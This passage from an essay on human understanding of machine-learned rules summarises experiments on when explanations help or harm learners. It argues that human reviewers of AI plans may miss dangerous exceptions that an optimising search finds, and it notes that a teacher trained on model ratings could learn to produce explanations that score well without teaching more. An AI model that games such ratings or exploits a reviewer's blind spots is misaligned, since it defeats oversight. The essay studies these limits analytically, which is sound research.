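In another experiment, they found that how well people understood a rule depended on the names in it as well as its complexity. In one of their sample rules, p holds between X and Y if p1 links X to some Z and also links Z to Y, where p1 covers both fathers and mothers. It takes a moment to work out that p means "grandparent", but most people would see it at once if p1 were named "parent".

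*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) argues that AI systems that do science should aim for the ultra-strong standard and points out that different scientists may need different explanations.

### When explanations help and when they harm

Ai and colleagues measured the effect of an explanation as

effect = accuracy after studying examples with the explanation − accuracy after studying examples alone

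Explaining a program's learned rules to people can have a negative effect. Three early trials used noughts and crosses and found no consistent effect. Many of the adults already played well, and the schoolchildren seemed overwhelmed by the amount of information. The researchers then disguised the game as the Island Game, in which a player wins by controlling three territories on one island or three with the same resource. They compared two groups of 29 people from an online sample, leaving out those who started unusually well or badly. One group saw only the correct moves, while the other also saw explanations based on the program's rules.

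| Position | The program's rule | Result of explaining it |
|---|---|---|
| Win in one move | Complete a set of three | No clear difference |
| Win in two | Make two pairs and leave the opponent with none | Better than self-study (p = 0.028) |
| Win in three | Make one pair, so that the opponent has to block it and leave you a win in two | Performance fell (p = 0.005) |

Ai and colleagues explain these results with a "cognitive window", which has two limits. The first concerns learning the rule. They treat a learner as someone searching through all the programs she could build from the available parts. In their set-up, a program of n rules has about

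(4 × 2³)ⁿ = 32ⁿ

possible forms, because there are four templates for each rule and two choices for each of up to three slots. That makes about a thousand possible programs with two rules, a million with four and 34 billion with seven. From the written answers, Ai and colleagues estimated that the online participants could manage two rules and a separate group of students four. Winning in three takes seven.

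An explanation also won't help if applying it takes as much mental work as solving the problem without it. The rule for winning in one move saves no work, because following it means doing what people would have done anyway. The rule for winning in two does save work, because counting pairs is easier than imagining each of the opponent's replies. The program that builds an endgame database is easily short enough to learn, but applying it would take far more mental work than a person could do.

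The window is a sensible idea, but this experiment supports it only modestly. Ai and colleagues used the same experiment to estimate how many rules people could manage and to confirm that limit. The experiment included only three kinds of position, and winning in three differed from the others in difficulty as well as in the number of rules. A better test would estimate each person's limit first and then predict which new explanations will harm them.

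### Explanations written by language models

In *Ultra Strong Machine Learning*, Ai, Langer and colleagues (2025) tried to teach people how to find a fault in an electrical circuit with as few tests as possible. The best first test divides the possible faults into two equal groups. With eight possible faults, a test that splits them four and four gives 1 bit of information, while one that separates a single fault from the other seven gives about 0.54 bits on average. The researchers also tested whether people could apply the strategy to blocked water pipes and to finding a number in an ordered list.

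The analysis covered 144 people. Forty studied without explanations, 62 also read explanations that language models had written from a program's rules, and 42 read short explanations by experts. The groups did not differ significantly on any of the three tasks. In a later exploratory analysis of the 56 people who had done better on their first question, the experts' explanations helped with circuits, but the language models' explanations didn't.

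The strategy can be stated in one sentence, so the concept's complexity can't fully account for the result. Ai and colleagues point to the length and detail of the language models' explanations. Three language models, two of which had also written explanations, judged the quality of explanations. On two tasks from earlier studies, they rated explanations produced by the same method above the hand-written ones that had successfully taught people. A teacher trained on such ratings could learn to produce explanations that are rated higher but don't teach people any more. The study used models from early 2025 and earlier, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1, and newer ones may explain better.

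### Building large concepts from small ones

People learn calculus in many steps, so a limit on how much they can take in at once needn't limit what they can eventually learn. Ai and colleagues suggested in 2020 that teachers should divide complex rules into small parts and teach those first. *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching* (2022) studied how the order of such lessons affects learning. Its explanations helped people rediscover merge sort, which sorts a list by repeatedly merging shorter sorted lists.

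To teach the hardest species of amoeba, a teacher could first introduce the word "mixed" for an amoeba that is dark or round but not both. The rule for the species is then "large and mixed, or small and not mixed". The student learns two rules with four mentions each instead of one with ten. The difference grows with the number of features. For a species defined by having an even number of 16 features, the shortest single rule has 256 mentions, but a student who combines the features one at a time needs only 15 rules with four mentions each.

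This helps only if the concept has reusable parts. With 20 yes-or-no features, there are about a million kinds of object. A concept can include or exclude each kind, so there are about 2 to the power of a million possible concepts. Descriptions of up to 10,000 bits can cover only a tiny fraction of these, whatever vocabulary the teacher invents beforehand. Real concepts are much more orderly than concepts chosen at random, but the exceptions to a real rule may have no pattern. A student who learned ten new exceptions every working day would know about 25,000 of the million in the earlier example after ten years.

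Ideas that are easy to learn separately may still be hard to use together. The rule for winning in three builds on the rule for winning in two, which people had studied in the same session, and the explanation still did harm. But the experiment took at most an hour, whereas chess masters practise for years until they recognise complicated patterns at a glance. These experiments are therefore much better evidence about what people can learn in an hour than about what they could learn in a career.

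A group of specialists can understand more than one person can. A physicist could learn the effect behind the transistor attack while an engineer learned how the memory works. But the danger comes from the combination of these two facts, so the specialists would still have to notice that they matter together.

### When a rough grasp is enough

A rough idea of a concept may be enough for a reviewer. In The Spectator's *Brace of bishops*, a chess columnist recalls playing two bishops against a knight in 1975 with "no idea what the correct strategy was". He tried to crowd the enemy king and knight into a corner. That was enough to win the knight in 25 moves, half the number he was allowed, although his opponent presumably didn't know the perfect defence either.

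Somebody who learns the rule but not its million exceptions is right in 999 of every 1,000 of the billion cases. That would be good enough for most purposes if the plans she judged were picked at random. But a search for the best-looking plan, like the SmartVault's, may well end up at one of the exceptions.

A reviewer is much safer if she knows where her rule stops working. An engineer can design a bridge with Newton's laws while knowing not to trust them near the speed of light. That limit can be stated in one sentence, but relativity takes years to learn. Likewise, the reviewer could reject any plan that goes beyond the conditions she understands. This works if the boundary is simple and she can tell which side of it a plan is on. If the exceptions are scattered among ordinary cases, as the conditions for the transistor attack appear to be, she can't know where the rule fails without learning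 the exceptions themselves.

Partial knowledge can also be worse than none. Ai and colleagues think people did worse on wins in three because they had learned only part of the rule. A reviewer who has half-learned a concept might reject safe plans and approve dangerous ones she would previously have questioned.

The Kling–Horwitz position was an approximation of this kind. For more than a century, a defender who reached it had good reason to feel safe, because no opponent knew a reliable way to win. An expert reviewing a plan to head for that position would have approved it. She would probably have been right if the opponent were human, but a machine with Thompson's database would have won.
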